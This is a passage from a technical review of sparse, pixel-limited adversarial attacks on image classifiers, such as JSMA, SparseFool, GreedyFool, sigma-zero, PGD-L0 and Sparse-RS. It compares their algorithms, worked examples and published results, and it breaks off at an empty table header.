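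They limited the attacks to 8 pixels on the CIFAR datasets and 196 on ImageNet, and used the ResNet18 network throughout:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 time (µs) | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 time (µs) | ImageNet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 15.31% | 3 | 2.97% |
| FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 45.30% | 751 | 54.89% |
| Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 | 43.87% | 61,166 | out of memory |
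| Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 49.78% | 51,065 | out of memory |

The limits may really refer to colour values. The JSMA had four steps on the CIFAR datasets, which would change eight colour values. FastJSMA's changes on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 length of 1.53, which also fits eight large changes better than 24.

FastJSMA matches the success rate of the non-targeted JSMA but takes only 2.9% as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% as long on CIFAR-100. It is also the only one of the three saliency attacks that runs on ImageNet, where it does far better than random choice. It needs repeated attempts to match the non-targeted JSMA's 43.79% success rate on CIFAR-10. Its own rate was 35.2% with one candidate and 44.7% with ten in the same series of tests. The extra attempts raised the time per image only from 314 to 417 microseconds. The weighted JSMA is more effective than FastJSMA on both CIFAR datasets,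 but takes 25 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 68 times as long on CIFAR-100.

### Whether FastJSMA is equivalent to the JSMA

Gao and colleagues describe their formula as "mathematically equivalent" to the JSMA's saliency computation. They don't name the loss, but squared error makes the comparison easy. With a loss of half the sum of (fᵢ − label i)², and the virtual labels held constant, the two gradients are

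g⁻ = ∇fₛ − √N × ∇fₐ

g⁺ = ∇fₛ − the sum of ∇fᵢ over all classes other than s

At a single pixel, g⁺ equals α − β, where α is the derivative of the source class's output and β is the sum of the others'. The non-targeted JSMA multiplies α and β, and only if α is negative and β is positive. Adding and multiplying can produce opposite rankings:

| | α | β | Non-targeted JSMA score | g⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
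| First pixel | −10 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Second pixel | −3 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

The attacker moves against the gradient of the loss, so a more negative g⁺ is a stronger reason to brighten a pixel. FastJSMA's second gradient favours the first pixel, which the JSMA rejects, so the two rules are different. The first pixel may well be the better choice, since it lowers the source class much faster than the others.

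If the outputs are probabilities, β equals −α, so g⁺ is 2α. If there is also no candidate class, g⁻ is α. Both gradients then rank pixels exactly as the non-targeted JSMA on probabilities does, so one of them is redundant. The original rule doesn't need a pair search in this case either. Gao and colleagues define the JSMA with probabilities but do not test this faster exact version, which would be a more demanding comparison for FastJSMA than one that searches over pairs.

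Using a different loss in FastJSMA would not, in general, make its rule equivalent to the JSMA's. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) use the chain rule to show that the gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. Changing the loss changes the weights, but it cannot turn the sum into the JSMA's product or add the JSMA's two conditions. FastJSMA is better understood as a fast loss-gradient attack with the JSMA's aims.

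### The saliency map as an interchangeable part

Researchers can replace the saliency map with other ways of combining the Jacobian's rows and measure the effect. Sheatsley and colleagues split the components of an attack into two groups. The "surface" turns the Jacobian into a direction, using a loss, a saliency map and a norm. The "traveler" changes the image, using an optimiser and, optionally, a random starting point and a change of variables that keeps pixel values within range. Their four losses, three maps, three norms, four optimisers and two optional features give 576 combinations, of which 568 were new.

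In this scheme the JSMA has a saliency map and an L0 norm but no loss. Sheatsley and colleagues modified the map to remove the target and the fixed direction. A feature scores zero if the source class's derivative has the same sign as the sum of the others'. Otherwise its score is

|derivative of the source class| × sum of the other classes' derivatives

The sign of the score gives the direction of change. The attack changes one feature at a time, so the experiments do not test the JSMA's pair search. They also cover only untargeted attacks.

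The alternatives were to use no saliency map or to use one based on DeepFool, an attack that moves an image towards the nearest boundary between classes. This map uses the difference between the gradients of the source class and the closest competing class, so other classes cannot distort it.

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues measured the share of pixels that each of 192 L0 attacks had to change to bring accuracy below 1%. The JSMA needed 17% and ranked about thirtieth, while the best attack needed 10%. They concluded that the JSMA "was held back by its saliency map", because using the DeepFool map or no map was almost always better.

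They then compared parts of attacks across seven datasets and many limits on the size of the change and the computing time. They judged each attack by how closely it followed the best result of any attack at every budget. Using no saliency map was better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons. These include L2 and L-infinity attacks, for which Papernot and colleagues did not design the map. They also concluded that, for L0 attacks on MNIST, the JSMA's map is likely to outperform DeepFool's, the opposite of their earlier finding. The findings may differ because the earlier measurement used only the budget needed for near-total failure, while this one covered all budgets.

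The effect of the map also depends on the network. Attacks without a map beat attacks with the JSMA's map in about half of the paired comparisons on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and in 79% on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Results may not carry over between datasets, as the ranking of attacks on CIFAR-10 bore little relation to their ranking on the other six datasets under any of the three norms.

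## Finding the smallest set of pixels by optimisation

The JSMA and its variants pick pixels a few at a time and never undo a choice. Minimum-count attacks search for the fewest changes that cause an error, and most can later drop a pixel that proves unnecessary.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

Given an image x and a target class t, the attacker wants the perturbation δ with the fewest non-zero entries such that x + δ is a valid image that the network labels t.

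Gradient descent, which repeatedly steps down the slope of a function, cannot directly minimise the number of changed pixels. Shrinking a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged, so the slope is zero. The count falls only when a pixel's change reaches exactly zero, and then it drops by one.

Trying every set of pixels takes too long, especially because the attacker would also have to check whether any combination of new values works for each set. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

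Finding the smallest set is hard because the same pixels have to satisfy several conditions. The target class must score higher than every other class, so even a linear network with ten classes imposes nine conditions, each on a different weighted sum of the pixels, and a pixel that helps with one may hurt another. If a single weighted sum decided the label, sorting the pixels by their gains would be enough.

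Like the JSMA, the attacks below therefore give only an upper limit on the number of changes needed.

### Starting from every pixel and removing them

The L0 attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 begins with a perturbation of the whole image and narrows it down:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run an L2 attack on the allowed pixels, to find a short perturbation δ that gives the target label.
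3. At the altered image, compute the gradient g of the attack's loss, which is the gap between the highest other logit and the target's logit.
4. For each allowed pixel, multiply the gradient by the change. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
5. Return to step 2. When the L2 attack fails, keep the last perturbation that worked.

Suppose the L2 attack has changed one pixel by 0.5 where the slope of the loss is 0.1, and another by 0.1 where the slope is 2. These changes reduce the loss by about 0.05 and 0.2, so the attack freezes the first pixel, although it changed more. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but Carlini and Wagner found that it gave L0 counts 1.5 times as high. Their formula picks the pixel with the lowest gᵢ × δᵢ, the slope times the change. This product is negative when a change lowers the loss, so the formula matches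 their explanation only if the product is read as the size of the reduction.

The constant c, which weights the loss in the L2 attack, starts at 0.0001 and doubles until the attack succeeds. If c passes 10¹⁰, the attack stops. Each round starts from the previous round's solution, which usually needs only a small adjustment after one more pixel is frozen.

The JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty set and adding pixels. It scores each pixel by its slope before changing it, and usually sets it to black or white. Carlini and Wagner's attack scores each pixel using the change it has already made in an image that has the target label. In every round, it can adjust the remaining pixels to any value to compensate for the ones it has frozen. The attack is still greedy, because it never unfreezes a pixel. It also stops at the first failure, even if freezing a different pixel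 would have worked. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)".

They tested the attack only with chosen targets, using the easiest, a random and the hardest wrong label. The table gives the average count over successful attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Dataset | Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner's L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
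| MNIST | JSMA on logits | 20 | 56 | 180 |
| MNIST | JSMA on probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner's L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA on logits | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA on probabilities | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner's L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on all images, except that the JSMA on logits reached the hardest MNIST target only 98% of the time. The JSMA had no cap on the number of changes, so its averages can exceed the 112 pixels that Papernot and colleagues allowed. Compared with the better JSMA version in each column, the L0 attack needed a third to a half as many changes on MNIST and a sixth to a third as many on CIFAR-10.

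The CIFAR-10 rows may mix units. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels for their own attack but say they use both pixels and colour values when comparing it with the JSMA, and the table does not show which unit applies. Their attack changes less than the JSMA either way. For a random target, it changes 13 pixels, which contain at most 39 colour values, fewer than the 58 changes that the better JSMA version needed. The same check gives the same ranking for the easiest and hardest targets.

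On ImageNet, where the JSMA's pair search took too much computation to run, the L0 attack reached every target. The 410 pixels it changed for a random target are 0.46% of a 299 by 299 photograph, whereas 16 pixels are 2% of an MNIST digit. The hardest targets required changing over a hundred times as many pixels as the easiest. The ImageNet columns are headed "untargeted" and "least likely", although the text describes taking the easiest and hardest of 100 random targets.

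Papernot and colleagues started from a black image and produced four recognisable digits. When Carlini and Wagner repeated this test with their stronger attacks, they could not recognise any digit in the results. At least on their network, then, an image could be assigned a digit's label without containing recognisable strokes.

The changes in the MNIST images are still noticeable, especially when the attack makes the network classify a 7 as a 6. Defensive distillation added little protection. On distilled networks, the average number of pixels changed for a random target rose from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

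The main drawback is running time. Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks are two to ten times slower than their optimised JSMA code and take no more than a few minutes per image. The later timing by Combey and colleagues on CIFAR-10 works out to about ten minutes per target.

### SparseFool: treating the boundary as flat

For a faster method, Modas and colleagues replaced the number of changed pixels with the L1 length, the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes. When the decision boundary (the surface that separates images with different labels) is flat, minimising the L1 length tends to change only a few pixels.

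Suppose that crossing the boundary requires raising a score by 3, and that the score has a slope of 3 in one pixel and 1 in another. If pixel values have no limits, the smallest L2 change moves the first pixel by 0.9 and the second by 0.3. The smallest L1 change moves only the first pixel, by 1, because moving the second pixel by the same amount raises the score less.

An attack can fail if it ignores the valid range of pixel values. An L1 version of DeepFool fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the values to the valid range reduced its success rate to 13%.

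SparseFool handles the limits as it goes:

1. Run ordinary DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. At that point, subtract the gradient of the original class's logit from that of the new class's logit. The result, w, gives the direction in which the boundary faces, and the attack treats the boundary as a flat plane.
3. Take the input value with the largest entry in w and move it as far as needed to reach the plane, or as far as its limits allow.
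4. If the image has not reached the plane, move the value with the next largest entry, and so on.
5. If the label has still not changed, because the real boundary curves away, start again from the altered image.

A parameter λ makes the attack aim beyond the boundary. With higher values, the attack succeeds more often and in fewer rounds, but it also changes more pixels.

Even with a flat boundary, minimising the L1 length can change more pixels than necessary. Suppose the score must rise by 1.5. One pixel has a slope of 3 but can rise by only 0.1, while another has a slope of 2 and can rise by 1. SparseFool raises the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.6, for an L1 length of 0.7. Raising only the second pixel, by 0.75, would also work, and would change one pixel instead of two at a slightly higher L1 length.

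In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network, SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels (about 13 of 1,024) and took 0.69 seconds per image, while the JSMA changed 3.91% and took 8.73 seconds. The JSMA was at a disadvantage because Modas and colleagues gave it a random target, although they let it stop early if it reached another wrong label. On MNIST, SparseFool changed 1.66% of the pixels and the JSMA 4.85%. On four ImageNet networks, SparseFool changed between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels and always succeeded, taking about seven seconds per image.

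The same experiments show how far SparseFool can be from the true minimum. The one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that does not use gradients, fooled the ResNet18 network by changing 0.2% of the pixels, or about two. It took 167 seconds per image, and Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images. On MNIST it did much worse than SparseFool, changing 9.43% of the pixels.

Modas and colleagues tested SparseFool only in untargeted attacks. They say that running DeepFool towards a particular class would easily make SparseFool targeted, but Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, describe SparseFool as unable to carry out targeted attacks.

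### GreedyFool: adding pixels, then pruning

GreedyFool returns to adding pixels one by one, but follows this with a clean-up stage. The adding stage works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current image.
2. Multiply it at each pixel by a weight for how hard a change there would be to see.
3. Add the pixel or pixels with the highest products to the selected set.
4. Update all the selected pixels along the current gradient, and repeat until the label changes.

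The visibility weights come from two networks that Dong and colleagues train against each other. A generator predicts where noise would be conspicuous and reduces it there, while a discriminator learns to distinguish the noisy images from the originals. The 30% of pixels where changes would be most visible get a weight of zero, so the attack never selects them, and the 25% where changes would be least visible get full weight.

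The pruning stage tries restoring the pixel with the smallest change. If the label is still wrong, or rescaling the remaining changes makes it wrong, the pixel keeps its original value. Otherwise the attack marks the pixel as necessary and moves on to the next.

On CIFAR-10, GreedyFool changed a median of 4 pixels, compared with 13 for both SparseFool and the JSMA. On ImageNet, it changed a median of 27, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool. When each colour value could change by at most 10 levels out of 255, the ImageNet medians rose to 222.5 for GreedyFool and 615 for SparseFool.

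With that limit, Dong and colleagues also switched parts of the attack on and off:

| Version | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537.1 | 188 |
| Adding and pruning | 426.8 | 161 |
| Adding with visibility weights | 607.2 | 243.5 |
| Adding with visibility weights, and pruning | 552.1 | 222.5 |

Pruning removes a fifth of the pixels on average, which confirms that greedy selection includes unnecessary ones. The visibility weights increase the number of pixels changed, because they rule out some of the most effective ones, but they also make the changes harder for a program to detect. A classifier that Dong and colleagues trained to spot altered images was right 67.9% of the time with the weights and 75.35% without them.

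Using only the sign of each gradient entry, as the fast gradient sign method does, raised the mean count in the adding stage from 537 to 1,149. Dong and colleagues suggest that a dense attack can succeed without the entries' relative sizes because its many small contributions still add up, while a sparse attack makes too few contributions for this to work.

GreedyFool was also tested on targeted attacks, using a loss that compares the target's logit with the highest other logit. On ImageNet, it reached the target on 15.5% of images when limited to 200 pixels, 43.6% at 400, 84.9% at 1,000 and 98% at 4,000. If each image is counted in the lowest pixel range in which the attack succeeded, the mean is at least 474 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 410 for random targets on the same type of network, Inception v3. Their slower attack may still find targeted perturbations with fewer pixels,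 although the images differed and GreedyFool was also designed to avoid visible changes.

### σ-zero: a count with a slope

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise. They presented the attack at the ICLR conference in 2025. It treats every colour value as a separate feature, and the quantity it minimises is

loss + smooth count / d

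where d is the number of input values. The loss is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative, plus 1 if the network still gives the correct label. The smooth count never exceeds d, so the second term never exceeds 1. An adversarial example therefore always scores better than an image that the network labels correctly, however many values it changes.

This arrangement makes the attack alternate between two tasks. While the label is correct, the slope of the margin pushes the image towards the boundary. Once the label is wrong, the loss is zero and flat. Only the smooth count still has a slope, so the attack shrinks the perturbation until the correct label returns or the run ends. The extra 1 is constant, so it does not affect the direction of the search. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, σ-zero needs no search for a constant that balances the two terms.

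The smooth count adds up, over all the input values,

x² / (x² + σ)

where x is the change to that value and σ is a small constant, set to 0.001. A value that has not changed counts 0, and one that has changed a lot counts almost 1:

| Size of change | Contribution to the count | Slope of the contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
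| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |

The slopes show how strongly the smooth count pulls each change back towards zero. The pull is very weak on large changes, which already count as one, and strongest on changes of around 0.02. It fades as a change approaches zero, so gradient descent leaves many tiny changes in place. A thousand values that have each changed by 0.01 add only 91 to the smooth count, even though all thousand have changed. The attack therefore needs a threshold that resets small changes to exactly zero.

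The full procedure starts with no perturbation, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3, then repeats these steps, normally 1,000 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss plus the scaled smooth count.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the largest entry becomes 1 or −1.
3. Move the perturbation against this gradient by η, and clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.
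4. Reset every change smaller than τ to zero.
5. Reduce η along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.
6. If the label is wrong, raise τ by 0.01 × η to force a sparser solution. If it is correct, lower τ by the same amount.
7. If the label is wrong and the perturbation has fewer changes than any earlier success, save it.

Dividing the gradient by its largest entry makes the step size independent of the network and the image size. In the first step, the smooth count has no slope because nothing has changed yet, so the margin alone sets the direction. The threshold then resets every value whose slope is less than 30% of the steepest, as well as any value with less than 0.3 of room to move. A reset value can come back later only if a single step moves it by at least τ. Once η falls below τ, the attack can drop values but no longer add them.

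### How σ-zero compares with its rivals

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other minimum-count attacks on 18 networks, most of them trained to resist adversarial examples. They tested it only in untargeted attacks. Three of the rivals work quite differently. BBadv starts from an image that already has a wrong label and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. FMN takes quick gradient steps and was designed for several measures of the size of a change, not specifically for L0. VFGA adds random noise to selected values.

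The table gives the median number of changed values, with the mean time per image in seconds in brackets:

| Network | σ-zero | BBadv | FMN | VFGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks | 16 (0.31) | 19 (0.77) | 29 (0.21) | 27 (0.05) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 11 (0.73) | 16 (4.68) | 26 (0.59) | 24 (0.59) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 (0.43) | 34 (5.28) | 52 (0.24) | 51 (0.32) |
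| ImageNet, no defence | 5 (1.18) | 7 (232) | 12 (0.73) | 14 (1.22) |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity attacks | 23 (5.72) | 31 (178) | 58 (4.28) | 66 (33.9) |

FMN is somewhat faster than σ-zero but needs between 1.6 and 2.5 times as many changes. BBadv comes closest to σ-zero in the number of values changed, within two on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, but it is about 200 times slower on the undefended ImageNet network. With 100 steps instead of 1,000, σ-zero still fooled every network on every image, while several other attacks began to fail.

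The ImageNet medians look lower than they would for correctly labelled images alone, because an image the network already gets wrong counts as zero changes. Cinà and colleagues list the undefended network's accuracy as 76.5%, so nearly a quarter of images may need no changes. The median of 5 colour values is also not comparable with the 48 pixels that Carlini and Wagner report for the easiest target. Their figure is a mean over correctly labelled images, on a different network and with at most 100 targets to choose from.

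SparseFool did much worse in this comparison than in the tests by Modas and colleagues, who introduced it. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 57% of images and changed a median of 3,072 values, which is every value in the image. Modas and colleagues had reported 100% success with about 1% of pixels changed on their own undefended networks. An attack that moves one value at a time should not alter the entire image, so the gap may come from the software or its settings, such as rounding errors being counted as changes. These figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking SparseFool.

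The default settings of σ-zero do not suit every network. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically against L0 attacks, it needed a median of 144 and 187 changes, far more than FMN's 32 and 26. Raising σ to 1 and lowering the initial threshold to 0.1 reduced these medians to 27 and 22. With σ at 1, a change of 0.3 counts as only 0.083, so the optimisation also pushes large changes towards zero. An evaluator who used only the defaults would have greatly overestimated how many changes these two networks can withstand.

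### Which parts of σ-zero matter

Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack on two CIFAR-10 networks. The paper's labels for these networks seem to be wrong, because the results for the full attack match those of the two networks trained against L1 attacks. The median counts were:

| Version | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
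| No gradient normalisation | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold, no normalisation | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |
| No threshold, no normalisation | 3,004 | 3,064 |

Without the threshold, the attack changes nearly all of the 3,072 values, as expected from the arithmetic of the smooth count. Without normalisation, the number of changed values roughly doubles. Adjusting the threshold during the run barely matters when the gradient is normalised, although Cinà and colleagues call every component essential. On the second network, the adjustment raises the success rate within 50 changed values from 79.8% to 82.9%. It matters much more without normalisation, because a fixed threshold may then be far too high or too low for the size of the steps.

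Every version in the table keeps the smooth count, so the experiment does not measure how much it contributes. The natural comparison would be a plain margin attack with the same threshold and normalisation.

### Changing connected regions

The attacks above can scatter their changes across the image. Group-sparse attacks divide the image into groups of neighbouring pixels and try to change as few groups as possible.

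*Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) groups pixels by sliding a square mask across the image. On a 32 by 32 image, moving a 2 by 2 mask two pixels at a time gives 256 separate groups, while moving it one pixel at a time gives 961 overlapping groups. The attack adds a penalty that favours perturbations confined to a few groups. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) instead penalises the number of groups that contain any change, and limits the size of each change. Its formula includes a chosen target class.

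Overlapping groups complicate counting how many groups an attack changes. In a row of four pixels with the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, changing pixels 2 and 3 affects all three groups, although the middle group contains both pixels. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) therefore defines the count as the smallest number of groups that together contain every changed pixel, which is one in this case. Its group version uses a mask of zeros and ones to mark which groups the attack may change.

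The most recent of these attacks is ATOS, from *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Like σ-zero, it minimises a smooth substitute for the count, but its substitute allows overlapping groups. A group can be one colour value, all the colour values of a pixel, or a block of adjacent pixels, so the same method can count changes by value, by pixel or by connected region. ATOS also controls how much any value changes, using the logarithm of a sum of exponentials as a smooth approximation of the largest change.

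The main benefit the ATOS paper claims is easier interpretation. A changed block can show which part of an object the network relies on, and the paper describes the altered image as replacing key regions of the original class with features of the target class. However, the penalty favours compact regions whether or not the network responds to them as units, so a compact perturbation alone is weak evidence about how the network recognises the object. A low group count also does not mean that few pixels changed, since ten separate 2 by 2 blocks can contain 40 pixels.

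## Attacking within a fixed number of pixels

Unlike σ-zero and the other minimum-count attacks, a fixed-budget attack starts from a limit. It may change at most k pixels, each to any valid colour, and it succeeds only if it causes the error within that limit. The attacker therefore looks for the perturbation δ that makes the loss as high as possible, subject to

(number of pixels that δ changes) ≤ k and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

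A fixed limit suits evaluators because every image has a yes-or-no result. They can report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without the attack, and compare networks at the same k. They can also run several attacks on one image and count it as broken if any of them succeeds. The drawback is that a fixed-budget attack must be rerun for each k, whereas a minimum-count attack gives the robust accuracy at every k in a single run, as Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*.

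An evaluator can use a minimum-count attack in place of a fixed-budget one by counting only the successes that changed at most k pixels, but it tends to do worse. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, σ-zero left a robust accuracy of 19% to 37% at 20 pixels, compared with 5% to 14% for a combination of fixed-budget attacks. The test was a little unfair to σ-zero because it minimises the number of changed colour values, not the number of changed pixels.

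The limit on changed pixels is hard for gradient methods to handle. If two perturbations each change two pixels and have none in common, the perturbation halfway between them changes four. An attack limited to two pixels therefore cannot gradually blend one perturbation into the other, so it needs a way to switch pixels abruptly.

### Stepping, then keeping the largest changes

PGD-L0, which Croce and Hein introduced, adapts projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a standard attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the result to the nearest image that the limits allow. This second move is the projection. Each round of PGD-L0 works as follows:

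1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss of the correct class.
2. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, multiply it by a step size η and add it to the current image.
3. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Compute each pixel's gain: the squared distance from the stepped value to the original value, minus the squared distance from the stepped value to the clipped value.
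5. Keep the clipped values of the k pixels with the largest gains, and reset all the others to their original values.

A colour pixel's gain is the sum of the gains for its three colours. If clipping does not affect a pixel, its gain is the square of its total change. Steps 3 to 5 find exactly the closest valid image, in L2 distance, that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

The table shows one round on an invented grey-scale image of five pixels, with k = 2 and η = 1. The absolute values of the slopes add up to 10, so each pixel moves by a tenth of its slope.

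| Pixel | Original | Slope of loss | After the step | After clipping | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.5 (reset) |
| D | 0.6 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.6 (reset) |
| E | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The attack keeps A and B. Suppose the slopes never change, as in a linear model. In the second round, A's gain grows to 0.64 and B's to 0.07, because both build on the changes they already have. C starts again from its original value, so its gain stays at 0.04 in this and every later round, and the attack never selects it.

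C is still a better choice than B. B can rise by only 0.1, which adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the loss, while turning C white would add 2 × 0.5 = 1. Even D, which could fall to 0, would add 0.6. Although every gradient in the example is exact, PGD-L0 increases the loss by a total of 3.5, while changing A and C would increase it by 4.2.

A longer step solves this particular problem. If a step would move a pixel by u but the pixel only has room to move by r, the gain is u² − (u − r)² = 2ur − r². For large steps the first term dominates, so the ranking approaches slope times room, which is the right ranking for a linear model. With η = 10, the gains of A, B, C and D are 5.76, 0.59, 1.75 and 0.84, and the attack picks A and C at once. Published tests do use long steps. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used one that moves the average colour value by 0.5 before clipping. However, the attack then relies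 on each slope holding over the pixel's whole range, which is risky in a real network. Long steps also leave the other asymmetry in place, since only selected pixels carry their changes into the next round.

PGD-L0 is much faster than CornerSearch, a gradient-free attack from the same paper that tests single-pixel changes and then combines the most promising ones. On CIFAR-10, PGD-L0 took 0.19 seconds per image for one value of k, while CornerSearch took 3.6 seconds. With 20 rounds and 10 random restarts, PGD-L0 was the strongest attack that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST at limits of four pixels or more, and it came close to CornerSearch on CIFAR-10. It did worse on large photographs. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a limit of 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

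### Separating where from how much

The attack in *Sparse-PGD* stores the choice of pixels separately from their colour changes. Every pixel has a magnitude p, the colour change it would get if selected. A mask m contains a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 for the others, and the perturbation is p × m.

Gradient steps cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so each pixel also has a score, which can be any real number. The attack passes the scores through a sigmoid function, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, and selects the k highest. The sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order, so it matters only for the gradients. Starting from random magnitudes and scores, each iteration goes like this:

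1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
2. Move the magnitudes by 0.25 in the direction of the sign of g, and keep them within the valid range.
3. Change each pixel's score in proportion to g × p × (slope of the sigmoid). The product g × p estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched the pixel on with its current colours.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.
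5. Stop if the label is wrong. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations, draw all the scores again at random.

The top-k selection has no useful derivative because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the mask. Step 3 therefore ignores the selection and treats the sigmoid of the scores as the mask.

Unselected pixels keep their scores from one step to the next, whereas in PGD-L0 they lose their changes. In the five-pixel example, once the magnitudes of B and C reach their upper limits, g × p is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for B and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for C. If we ignore the slope of the sigmoid, C's score therefore rises faster and eventually overtakes B's.

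This works only if C has a suitable magnitude while the attack is not using it. Suppose C's random starting magnitude is −0.2. Then g × p is −0.4, and its score falls. What happens next depends on which of two gradients the attack uses in step 2:

- The projected gradient multiplies g by the mask, so only the selected pixels' magnitudes change. C keeps its −0.2, and its score keeps falling until a redraw happens to select it.
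- The unprojected gradient multiplies g by the sigmoid of the scores, so every pixel's magnitude changes. C moves to 0.05 in one iteration, and its score starts to rise.

The attack uses only the sign of the result, and a sigmoid is always positive, so the unprojected version is equivalent to leaving out the mask. It prepares every pixel for selection, but for unselected pixels it relies on gradients measured while they are switched off. The projected version focuses on improving the current selection. Neither version is stronger on every network.

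An experiment in *Sparse-PGD* adds the parts of the attack one at a time. The attack uses the projected gradient and can change at most 20 pixels, and the target is a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD-L0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate magnitudes and mask | 58.0% |
| Mask chosen by continuous scores | 33.9% |
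| Random redrawing of the scores | 18.1% |

Separating the two choices makes the attack worse if nothing else changes. The improvement comes from the scores, which lower robust accuracy by 24.1 percentage points, and the redrawing, which lowers it by another 15.8. A redraw is partly a restart, and PGD-L0 has no restarts in this comparison. But even with five restarts and additional runs aimed at each wrong class, PGD-L0 left robust accuracy at 37.1% on the same network, twice as high as the full attack left it.

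### Swapping pixels at random

Sparse-RS, from Croce and colleagues, needs only the network's scores. It lowers a loss, which is the margin in an untargeted attack and the cross-entropy of the target class in a targeted one:

1. Pick k pixels at random and set each of their colour values to 0 or 1 at random, which gives each pixel one of eight extreme colours.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours and replace them with the same number of new pixels, chosen at random and given random extreme colours.
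3. Run the network on the new image. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on queries.

The attack always changes all k pixels it is allowed, because larger perturbations should cause an error sooner. Later swaps replace fewer pixels. In an untargeted attack with 50 pixels on ImageNet, the first swaps replace seven or eight pixels and the last replace one. A pixel that stays in the set keeps its colour, so the attack can recolour it only by dropping it and picking it again.

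Sparse-RS can escape the position where PGD-L0 got stuck. If A and B are white, a one-pixel swap has a 1 in 12 chance of replacing B with a white C, because it drops B with probability 1/2, picks C with probability 1/3 and makes C white with probability 1/2. The attack accepts this swap because it improves the result by 0.7.

Blind search sounds hopeless on a photograph with 50,176 pixels, but the attack does not need the best pixels, only good enough ones. Croce and colleagues analyse a linear model with d on/off features, and ask how long single swaps take to find k features that all rank among the best m. The expected number of queries is less than

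(d − k) × k × (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With 50,176 features, finding 50 among the best 5,000 takes fewer than 3,000 queries on average. Measuring each feature separately would take about 50,000.

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two ImageNet networks, VGG and ResNet. The targeted attacks aimed at a random wrong class and were allowed ten times as many queries as the untargeted ones. Success rates and mean query counts include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

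| Goal | Pixel limit | Query limit | VGG success | VGG mean queries | ResNet success | ResNet mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
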